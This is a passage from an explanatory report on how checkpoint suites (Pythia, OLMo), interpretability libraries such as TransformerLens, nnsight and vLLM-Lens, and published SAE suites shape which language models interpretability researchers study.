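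logit("Mary") − logit("John")

averaged over 70 sentences of this kind. The other tasks were to complete a range of years with a later year, to make a verb agree with its subject, and to choose "he" or "she" to match a name.

They then looked for a circuit at each checkpoint. They wrote a corrupted version of every sentence with the names swapped, so that "John" became the right answer. They scored each connection between two components by estimating how much the model's answer would change if that connection carried the activation from the corrupted sentence. The circuit is the smallest set of high-scoring connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance while all the other connections carry corrupted activations. They searched only for circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections.

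Tigges and colleagues then examined what the attention heads in each circuit were doing. Earlier research had described several kinds of head and ways to recognise them. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. A name-mover head copies the correct name to the end of the sentence. Tigges and colleagues scored every head in the circuit for each role and added up the scores, which gave a curve for each role over training.

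Finally, they compared the curves across sizes. They tested task performance in models up to 12B, but looked for circuits only in models up to 2.8B because of the compute required. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the names task. Larger models didn't always learn faster. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned the names task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model.

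The spacing of the saved checkpoints limits how exact these dates can be. Pythia has a checkpoint at step 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens) and the next at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). A head that is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000 could have formed at any point between them.

### What stays the same as training continues

Individual attention heads changed roles during training. In the 160M model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost this role late in training just as a head in a different layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

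To find out whether the method of solving the names task had changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out its steps in the finished 160M model. They then looked for the same steps at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. For each step, they calculated

(effect of disabling the heads in question) / (effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step)

The score was above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the other steps, with no dramatic shifts during training. The researchers concluded that the algorithm is stable even though the heads that carry it out change. This evidence is good but incomplete. The test covers only one known algorithm, and when a score is slightly above 50%, other components could be contributing in some other way.

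The "consistent" in the title therefore refers to the roles and the order of the steps. The number of components in a circuit varied over training and tended to be higher in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found even more turnover among induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, one of them Pythia 1B. Of the heads that belonged to the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both times, so a list of head numbers describes a circuit at one checkpoint.

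Tigges and colleagues point out that their tasks were easy enough for small models and that all their models came from one family. Harder tasks may have more than one workable solution, so different models could learn different algorithms.

### Tools that others added

Researchers have built other tools for Pythia's checkpoints. In an early forum post, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, two researchers shared SAEs for the MLPs of the 70M model, along with their training code. Neuronpedia has hosted a browsable set of SAEs for the deduplicated 70M model since April 2024. EleutherAI then released SAEs with 32,768 features for the 70M and 160M models, trained on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile.

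Sources disagree about what EleutherAI's Pythia SAEs were trained on, so this needs checking before the SAEs are used. On the download page, *sae-pythia-160m-32k*, EleutherAI describes them as trained on MLP outputs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, treats them as residual-stream SAEs and finds that they reconstruct the residual stream well, leaving 6% to 17% of the variance unexplained. They probably wouldn't reconstruct it this well if they had been trained on something else.

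Li used these SAEs to test a common method of tracing computations between layers. The method assumes that switching off one feature changes only the strengths of the active features at the next layer, not which features are active. On the public Pythia SAEs, the set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Li also wanted to compare SAEs trained from different seeds, but no public release had more than one seed, so Li had to train new ones.

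SAEs are hard to use across checkpoints because each checkpoint may need its own, so covering a single layer throughout training could take 154 SAEs. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows SAE features through the training of the 160M and 410M models, but in only four layers of each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder that spans checkpoints instead of layers. The checkpoints share one set of features, so a researcher can compare how strongly each checkpoint represents a given feature.

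Pythia is also useful to people who don't need its checkpoints. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses five Pythia models of different sizes because their training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) are public, so researchers can count how often each token occurred in training.

### How checkpoints limit the choice of model

Research on how abilities develop during training has to use the few model families whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, however good other models are. Outsiders can't add missing checkpoints to a model later, as they can with SAEs.

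The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) leaves out BLOOM, an earlier open family, because its first checkpoints probably came after the change being studied. The paper uses Pythia and small GPT-2 models trained for the study. Each GPT-2 run covered 10 billion tokens, with 30 checkpoints, and took about 70 hours on one workstation GPU. At that speed, a run as long as Pythia's would take nearly three months.

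### What Pythia can't show

Researchers can't use a model's checkpoints to find when an ability emerges if the model never acquires it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick the right label for a new item from examples in the prompt. Pythia-1.4B was at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so it couldn't be used to study how the circuit forms. OLMo 2 7B, a newer model, could do the task by 630 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Pythia's entire training run. OLMo 2 1B never learned the task, even after 4 trillion tokens, so model size matters as well as the amount of training.

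Pythia also reflects how people trained models in 2023. Its training text is almost all English, in passages of only 2,048 tokens. The suite contains only base models, with no checkpoints from instruction training or from training to reason at length, so researchers can't use it to find out when a model learns to refuse a request or check its own working. It remains suitable for questions about basic language learning, where small models already succeed.

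### OLMo and later suites

The main alternative to Pythia is OLMo, a family of models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes with their training data, code and checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues left the first OLMo out of their 2024 study because some checkpoints were missing. Ai2 has released much more since then, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate Ai2 set covering the start of that model's training, with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

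These models train for much longer than Pythia, but their early checkpoints are further apart:

| Model | Training tokens | First checkpoint after training starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024 version) | 3 trillion | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | about 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE (1B active, 7B in total) | 5 trillion | 20 billion tokens |

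In Pythia, the heads that Tigges and colleagues tracked had all appeared well before 20 billion tokens of training. Xu found an induction circuit already present at OLMoE's first public checkpoint, so its formation can't be dated. In OLMo 1B, the circuit passed Xu's threshold between 10 and 23 billion tokens, later than in Pythia. Xu's test differs from the one Tigges and colleagues used, which may explain some of the gap.

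OLMo's clearest advantage over Pythia is in the later stages of training, because Pythia has no post-training stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses seven checkpoints from the instruction training of OLMo 2 7B and 42 from three stages of Olmo 3. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with what Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls "the entire model flow", the materials from every stage of its development. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

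Researchers have adopted OLMo but still use Pythia. Some studies from 2026, such as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, use only OLMo models. Others still start from Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) focuses on Pythia-1B, adds two other Pythia sizes, and uses OLMo 2 7B to check whether the results hold for another architecture. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses both families, with the first OLMo instead of OLMo 2 because the first OLMo's checkpoints are closer together.

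Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, is closer to Pythia in design. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained with one recipe, and cites Pythia as a widely used suite of this kind. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports 1,707 checkpoints and an architecture in which only one layer in five uses full attention. The other four are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary from token to token. To repeat the study by Tigges and colleagues on Olmicro, a researcher would need new methods for the recurrent layers, which lack ordinary attention heads.

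## How do software libraries steer the choice of model?

To use an SAE or a checkpoint, a researcher needs software that can read and change activations while the model runs. PyTorch, the framework behind most open-weight models, allows this, but anyone who uses it directly has to learn how each model's code is organised. Interpretability libraries save them that work. TransformerLens, one of the most popular, covered only about 200 models up to version 2, so people who relied on it had to pick one of those or add another themselves. It now covers thousands. Software now rarely prevents anyone from studying an ordinary language model, but it still makes some much easier to study than others.

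### One implementation for every architecture

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found few open tools for looking inside models. Up to version 2, the library contained its own general-purpose transformer, HookedTransformer. To support a new architecture, a programmer had to reproduce its calculations in HookedTransformer and convert the published weights to fit. The original models usually came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and publishes Transformers, the standard library for running them.

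TransformerLens let researchers reuse code written for one supported model on another, often by changing little more than the model's name. GPT-2's original code keeps the query, key and value weights for attention in one combined matrix, while Llama's keeps them in three separate ones. TransformerLens gave both models the same layout and names. A researcher could record every activation with one command and look up "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" to get the residual stream entering the first layer of either model.

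HookedTransformer also simplified the weights by default. GPT-2 and Pythia use a normalisation step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result n(x). LayerNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. If the model next multiplies by a matrix W and adds b, the two steps can merge:

W(γ ⊙ n(x) + β) + b = W′n(x) + b′

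Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, W′ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of γ, and b′ = Wβ + b. This merging, called folding, doesn't change the model's output and leaves the researcher with fewer sets of weights to consider.

The library also centred the weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream makes no difference to the layers that read it. TransformerLens therefore subtracted the mean from everything the model writes to the stream. A vector of (5, 1, 3) in the original model would become (2, −2, 0), and n(x) would be the same for both. The library also centred the final logits, since adding one number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Centring the stream doesn't work for Llama or Gemma, because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

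TransformerLens's common implementation slowed the addition of new models. According to the change log in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, programmers added them a few at a time, with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2 in version 2.3.0, Llama 3.3 in 2.11.0 and Phi 4 in 2.12.0. Meyer, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, listed missing models among users' most common complaints. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and those who tried found it hard to make the TransformerLens version's logits match the original's.

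Small mismatches with the original models sometimes reached users. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected a setting that affects how Llama 3.1 represents word positions. Version 2.9.0 fixed strange outputs from the Bloom family and brought several other models closer to their behaviour in Transformers. Anyone who used the affected settings before these fixes was studying a slightly different model from the one the developer released, probably without knowing it.

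### Adapters instead of copies

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead runs the original Hugging Face code through a new loading class, TransformerBridge. A programmer writes an adapter that identifies the attention, MLP, normalisation and other parts of that code, and the library attaches hook points with standard names to them. Meyer had suggested a wrapper like this at the time of version 2.0, as one of several ideas that would probably not be the solution.

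*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. The model total includes the many altered versions that users upload, since one adapter covers a whole architecture. Support has since grown to more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families, according to the project's repository page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* (TransformerLens).

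Much of that growth came from AI. One large update to the repository added dozens of adapters that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped write. They cover translation models, audio models, models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and the original GPT. Larson is also building a Claude tool that drafts an adapter from a model's Hugging Face listing, and hopes to eventually automate the whole job.

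A library may list a model as supported before anyone has tested it at full size. For MiniMax M2, which has over 100 billion parameters, TransformerLens' developers checked the adapter on a tiny model with random weights and got an exact match. They listed the real models as needing "big-hardware verification". The tiny model is a reasonable test of whether the adapter connects the right parts, but it can't reveal problems that occur only at full size. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* therefore gives each model a status and a verification date. It also includes a score for text quality, tested only in English.

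Wrapping the original code hasn't removed every source of error either. Until the same update fixed it, the wrappers stayed in training mode, in which some models randomly switch off part of their activity and so could give different answers to the same prompt. The developers noticed only because one small test model happened to be one of them.

### Old code and old numbers

Code that loads a model with HookedTransformer should still run on version 3 of TransformerLens and give the same numbers as before. But the library's *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove that class, and the release announcement says the old hook names might also be removed. For now, "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" is an alias for the new name, "blocks.0.hook_in".

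TransformerLens's hook names also appear outside the library. For example, Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 Small SAE lists its location as "blocks.3.hook_resid_pre". If a future version of TransformerLens drops the aliases, software that loads such SAEs will need its own table to translate the names.

An old experiment can give different results when someone moves it to TransformerBridge, because the new class leaves the weights as the developer published them, while the old class processed them. To restore that processing, the user has to add a call to enable_compatibility_mode(). If they forget, the code may still run without an error.

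Folding and centring don't alter probabilities or differences between logits, so they don't affect the score Tigges and colleagues used for the names task, which is a logit difference. Centring does change the length of a residual-stream vector, from about 5.9 to 2.8 in the three-number example above. If an SAE was trained on centred activations and someone runs it on the raw model, its inputs will also have an offset that was absent from its training data.

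Some common analyses depend on the processing in less obvious ways. The TransformerLens migration guide highlights direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component pushes the model towards a particular word by multiplying the component's output by the final weight matrix. Folding builds the last LayerNorm's scales into that matrix, so researchers who work without folding must apply the scales separately or their estimates will be wrong.

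Another example is switching off an attention head by setting its output to zero. The old processing moved a constant part of each head's output into an offset shared by the whole layer, so zeroing the head left that constant in place. On raw weights, zeroing the head also removes the constant. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment on GPT-2 and correctly report different effects if one used processed weights and the other used raw weights.

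An old paper's figures are still correct for the processed model, but to reproduce them, readers need to know which loading class and settings the researchers used, not just the model's name.

Compatibility mode is also harder to get right on some newer architectures. It crashed on GLM models and gave slightly wrong results on StarCoder2 until the developers fixed both problems. They had missed these faults earlier because they ran their usual checks without the comparison against HookedTransformer. On Google's VaultGemma, the mode changed logits by as much as 9.6 even with every processing step turned off, so the developers excluded that model from the comparison and left the problem for later.

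### nnsight and models on other people's computers

nnsight avoids the need for an adapter by wrapping a PyTorch model directly. Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced it together with a service that runs large models for researchers. The user writes ordinary Python inside a block, for example to set the first layer's output to zero and save the output of the seventh. nnsight carries out these instructions as the model reaches each layer. NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, works with any PyTorch model and has special support for Transformers, image-generation models and vLLM, a fast engine for running language models.

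The disadvantage is that users have to work with each developer's own names for the parts of a model. A layer's output is under "model.transformer.h" in GPT-2 and under "model.model.layers" in Llama 3.1. Some parts return a single block of numbers and others return several, so code may need changes before it works on another model. Clément Dumas's add-on, nnterp, supplies common names. TransformerLens and nnsight have thus become more alike. Both run the original model, and both need someone to match each model's parts to common names before the same code can run on all of them.

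Adding one setting, remote=True, sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with US government funding that is free for research. The user then needs no GPU, which is very helpful for large models. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 gigabytes, far more than any gaming card can hold.

Researchers who depend on NDIF have to consider which models it hosts. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, a 2026 version of its front page, marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", presumably meaning loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Another version of the page, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, shows the 405B model alongside gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator. Users can ask the service to load other models, including training checkpoints, and NDIF's *Get Started* directs them to a status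 page for the current list.

The list is short because NDIF's hardware is limited. It has one machine with eight H200 GPUs, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and six machines with four older A40s each. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 at 8 bits, so the H200 machine can't hold both at once. Llama 3.1 70B is ready immediately, but users may have to wait for a less common large model to load.

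The models hosted on NDIF don't always match the available SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B is permanently loaded there and has SAEs from Llama Scope. NDIF also keeps Llama 3.1 70B loaded, but Goodfire made its 70B SAE for Llama 3.3. A researcher who wants to use that SAE remotely has to get Llama 3.3 loaded first.

### The models that other tools offer first

Several other tools sit on top of these libraries, and most are easiest to use with a handful of models.

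| Tool | Purpose | Models that work without extra preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA course | Teaching interpretability | GPT-2 in the introductory exercises |
| circuit-tracer, free online notebook | Tracing a computation | Gemma 2 2B |
| circuit-tracer, on the user's own GPU | Tracing a computation | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B |
| Neuronpedia's circuit tracer | Tracing without writing code | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, and Gemma 3 since January 2026 |
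| Neuronpedia's feature pages | Browsing features | Models with hosted SAEs, such as GPT-2 Small and all five sizes of Gemma 3 |
| SAELens | Training and loading SAEs | No default model |

Many people first learn about interpretability through ARENA, whose tutorials Callum McDougall wrote using TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens, students begin by programming GPT-2 from scratch. They then study induction heads and repeat the research that first explained how a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is poor at most things people now want from a language model, but it is small, and students can compare their answers with published results. When they start their own projects, they already have working code for GPT-2.

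SAELens doesn't favour a model in the same way. Users can train an SAE on any model the library can load, or download a published SAE. SAELens comes from Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and took over TransformerLens's code for inserting SAEs into a running model.

Circuit-tracer, a library that draws a graph of the features leading to a model's next word, has the strictest requirements. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used it on Gemma 2 2B with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed those features and strengthened features for California, the model's most likely answer became "Sacramento".

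Anyone can repeat this for free in Google Colab, an online notebook service, but only on Gemma 2 2B. The free machines have about 15 gigabytes of GPU memory, and tracing larger models can take up to 40. The library also needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Hanna and colleagues could use the ones from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, but they trained their own for the Llama and Qwen models in the table.

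The first version of circuit-tracer relied mainly on TransformerLens, with slower, experimental support for nnsight. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced an update that works with any model in Transformers once the user supplies a simple mapping of its parts. Neuronpedia used the update to add tracing for Gemma 3, which already had transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. A model without transcoders would also need them trained, which is harder than writing the mapping.

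Training checkpoints are easier to load for some model families than for others. TransformerLens has built-in rules for finding the checkpoints of Pythia and of a set of models from Stanford, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*. A researcher can request a Pythia checkpoint by its training step, without looking up how EleutherAI named the file.

Some of the people who make these tools also make the SAE suites. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, co-authored Gemma Scope, and McDougall is first author on the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Hanna helped lead the Pythia circuit study before writing circuit-tracer. This overlap probably helps the tools work together, and may be one reason Gemma models tend to be among the first that a new tool supports.

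### Faster engines

The Transformers library is convenient for running models but slow for large experiments. Two tools released in 2026 instead use vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many users at once.

The first, vLLM-Lens, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its developers timed it on OPT-30B, an older Meta model, by generating answers to 1,000 prompts while saving the residual stream at one layer. On a single GPU, it was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight that uses vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Saving the activations made it about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

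These figures may overstate vLLM-Lens's speed advantage, since its developers ran the tests on the computing cluster they had optimised it for. They also tested an unreleased version of nnsight, which matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four. TransformerLens and nnsight are more flexible, because vLLM-Lens initially worked only on the residual stream.

A library's speed and memory use affect which models people can study. vLLM-Lens can spread one model across several machines. Using 16 H100 GPUs, its developers tested three lie detectors on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Well-funded laboratories can now run this kind of experiment on the largest open-weight models, but a student with one gaming card still can't load them.

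interp-engine, from Neuronpedia, offers more places to read and change activations. It has 34 standard hook points, with the same names for every architecture. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, it finished generating a response about seven times faster. Throughput counts the total work done across many requests, so a person waiting for one answer would notice a smaller improvement.

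Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, and found errors in some of the other tools. TransformerLens lists far more models, but the two counts aren't comparable, because many models on its list are there because they share an architecture with one that somebody tested. Neuronpedia now uses interp-engine for all its public services, which lets it host larger models and raise its usage limits.

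### Who keeps the libraries running

The adapter work cost very little. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then the lead maintainer of TransformerLens, sought money on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects. Meyer asked for $10,000 to spend two months on the new design and $3,000 for an assistant. The full goal of $30,000 was enough to support the library for the rest of that year.

A supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations METR and Apollo Research. Nanda paid for the first two months, noting that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported having enough funding to work full time until the end of the year.

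In February 2026, Meyer stepped back and Jonah Larson became the main maintainer. Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer elsewhere, had been contributing since the previous autumn. The handover went smoothly enough for version 3.0 to come out two months later. Still, hundreds of projects had depended on one person's time, and without a successor the library might have stayed limited to its older models for much longer.

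Version 3.0 initially lacked some of version 2's features. For instance, its new loader couldn't split a model across several GPUs, so anyone who needed that had to keep using the old loader. The developers have since added this feature.

### What cheap adapters leave unsolved

Gemma 4 is the family for which joggyback wanted an SAE. TransformerLens has an adapter for it, interp-engine supports it, and nnsight can wrap it. A researcher with a large enough GPU can record its activations, change them, and train a simple classifier on them to detect a concept, all without a companion release. Library support hardly limits the choice of model for this kind of work any more, and if an adapter is missing, an AI model can help write one.

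Circuit tracing still depends on trained transcoders, and Gemma 2 2B needs 26 of the single-layer kind. Adapters that are easy to write may even make published SAEs and transcoders more important to the choice of model, because most models now have the other tools researchers need.

Unusual architectures are a further difficulty. Poolside's Laguna models have different numbers of attention heads in different layers, so code that assumes one number throughout will fail on them. TransformerLens can expose activations in these models and in HyenaDNA, a model of genetic sequences, but HyenaDNA has no attention and therefore no attention patterns to study. For Mamba-2, which is recurrent, the library can calculate a matrix that plays a similar role to an attention pattern, so researchers can compare the model with transformers, but this required someone to work out the mathematics first. Researchers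 who use well-established methods therefore have a good reason to choose a conventional transformer, even when the library can load something newer.

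## How concentrated is the research, and did the releases cause it?

Research on open-weight models concentrates on a few families, and SAE research concentrates on a somewhat different few. Gemma has a modest place in language-model research overall but appears in a great many SAE papers. The interpretability tools released for it are probably a large part of the reason. The counts below can't show how large, because none of them counts SAE papers separately.

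### Counts of model use

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. They gave the text of each paper to Gemma 4 31B and asked it to list every model the researchers had run, excluding those mentioned only as earlier work. When they checked 425 of the listed models by hand, about 95% were correct. A second pass with a Qwen model matched the first about 97% of the time.

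Of these papers, 22,883 used at least one open-weight language model, and at least half of those used three or more. The counts for different developers therefore overlap.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used language models for research. Dunivin separates papers that used one model family from those that used several. The single-family papers are more informative about researchers' preferences, since a benchmark paper may include a family just to be complete.

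| Developer and main family | Papers in Dong and colleagues | Share of their open-weight papers | Dunivin: share of one-family papers, first half of 2026 | Dunivin: share of papers with several families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 15,126 | 66% | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 8,788 | 38% | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Mistral | 5,359 | 23% | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Google (Gemma) | 4,372 | 19% | 1.9% | 14.6% |
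| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 17% | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Dunivin's percentages look lower partly because Dunivin also counts papers that used only closed models such as GPT. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used any open-weight family, 14% used Gemma and 67% used Qwen, according to Dunivin's figures. Dong and colleagues' total for Google may include some papers that didn't use Gemma, because they also class instruction-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, as open-weight language models.

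Most of these papers have nothing to do with a model's internals. *Modelpedia* (2026) is slightly more relevant, though it also covers much more than interpretability. It catalogues 1,026 findings about how models behave, mostly from papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reports a strong preference for Llama, GPT and Mistral.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 interpretability papers about grammar that appeared up to July 2025. BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT together account for 62%. The number of papers peaked in 2022, two years before Gemma Scope. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's lead to its early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. Interpretability research could evidently concentrate on a few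 models before anyone published a suite of SAEs, so concentration alone is not evidence that a suite caused it.

### Gemma's place in SAE research

Studies that compare several models give some indication of how much research relies on Gemma. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, three of them Gemma. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven, three of them Gemma. Neither includes a Qwen model, even though two thirds of open-weight papers in early 2026 used one. The choice of models follows the supply of published SAEs much more closely than general use. Both studies also include GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, which have had public SAEs since 2024.

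Some researchers explain their choice of model. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a chatbot represents its own character, uses Gemma 3 4B and describes it as one of the most modern models with official SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether feature labels still hold when the same text appears in another language or script. It uses Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2 to audit the tools that practitioners use, then repeats the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses Gemma Scope on the grounds that it was "the only publicly available set of SAE features with accompanying interpretations". That was probably wrong by then, since Neuronpedia hosted features for other models, but a mistaken belief about what is available can still influence the choice.

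A suite can also determine which layers of a model people study. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) investigates the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce. Its main experiments on sparsity and dictionary size use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because Gemma Scope has the most SAEs for those layers. They leave out Llama 3.1 8B because Llama Scope has only one sparsity level and two dictionary sizes per layer.

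These examples are good evidence that releases influence individual decisions, but they aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate Gemma's share of SAE research. If someone counted and found a share far above 14%, that would suggest something draws SAE researchers to Gemma in particular, and Gemma Scope would be the obvious candidate.

A high share for Gemma among studies that rely on ready-made SAEs still wouldn't prove that Gemma Scope caused the difference, partly because those studies have to use a model that has them. Gemma Scope's effect depends on what the researchers would have done without it. Some might have run the same study on Llama, so the suite only changed which model they used, while others might have dropped the idea. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination and on secrets a model has learned, which would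 be new work, but this is the developer's own account and gives examples without a count.

### How a benchmark fixes the choice

Shared benchmarks can keep researchers on a model long after its release. *SAEBench* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and others, compares SAEs on several tests. One of these, sparse probing, measures how accurately a classifier can label texts using only a few features. The benchmark comes with its own SAEs and also scores Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

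*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in the benchmark's own collection, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes, six sparsity levels and two models. One model is Gemma 2 2B, and all its SAEs in the collection read layer 12.

The easiest way to compare an eighth SAE design with the seven published ones is to train it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and download the others. Scores vary considerably between layers of the same model, and sparse probing scores rise in later layers, so results from a Qwen model or another layer of Gemma can't be compared directly with the published ones. A researcher who used a different model would need to train the seven older designs again on it, which would take 126 SAEs to match the full collection.

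Researchers were still taking the second route in October 2026, more than two years after Gemma 2 came out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reuses all 252 SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trains new SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with five random seeds, and also reports scores for Gemma Scope. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests its new design on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. On GPT-2 Small, it copies the location, dictionary size and approximate sparsity of SAEs that others had published. Some of its Gemma comparisons have gaps because neither SAEBench nor Gemma Scope has an SAE of the right size at that layer.

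Any benchmark with a fixed list of models creates the same pressure. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is meant for interpretability methods in general, so it could also affect which models researchers choose outside SAE research.

Testing a new SAE design on the standard model is good practice because readers learn more from a controlled comparison than from a score on a model nobody else has used. But a design could become accepted as the best based on results from one layer of one small model.

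### Sixty new SAEs for one study

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, August 2026) shows how much work a suite saves, and that researchers can manage without one. Upadhyaya and Sikdar investigated why models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply in other languages. They looked for SAE features that predict a harmful answer and features that identify the prompt's language, then measured how far the two sets overlap. They did this at every layer of three instruct models, in eight languages.

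For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers downloaded SAEs for all 42 layers from Gemma Scope. They trained their own for the other models, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 28 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each of these 60 SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, at most an eighth of what a Gemma Scope SAE received. The researchers used an existing open-source training library and followed settings that Andy Arditi had published with SAEs for the same two models, so they didn't have to design anything new. The resulting SAEs were good enough to use. When their copies replaced the real activations, the models kept about 98% to 99% of their predictive performance on text like the training text.

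For Llama, at least, Upadhyaya and Sikdar could have used Llama Scope, which covers all 32 layers of the base model, since they were willing to use base-model SAEs on an instruct model in Gemma's case. The two researchers, who work at one German university centre, still trained a full set. So a determined group with some computing power can work without a released suite, but it has to train the SAEs itself, as these two did for two models, while for Gemma they could download them.

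*From Insight to Action* (April 2026) uses SAE features to select training data. It uses published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but reports finding none for Qwen3 and trains its own. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope the same month.

Mixing downloaded and home-made SAEs also makes it harder to compare models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that in late layers, the features for harm and for language point in fairly similar directions in Llama and Qwen, with average cosines of about 0.30 and 0.34, but much less so in Gemma, where the cosine is around 0.1 for most languages. They attribute this difference to the models, but some of it could come from the SAEs. Gemma's SAEs differ from the others in their training text and sparsity rule, and they were trained on the base model. Their dictionaries have 16,384 features, a seventh as many as Qwen's.

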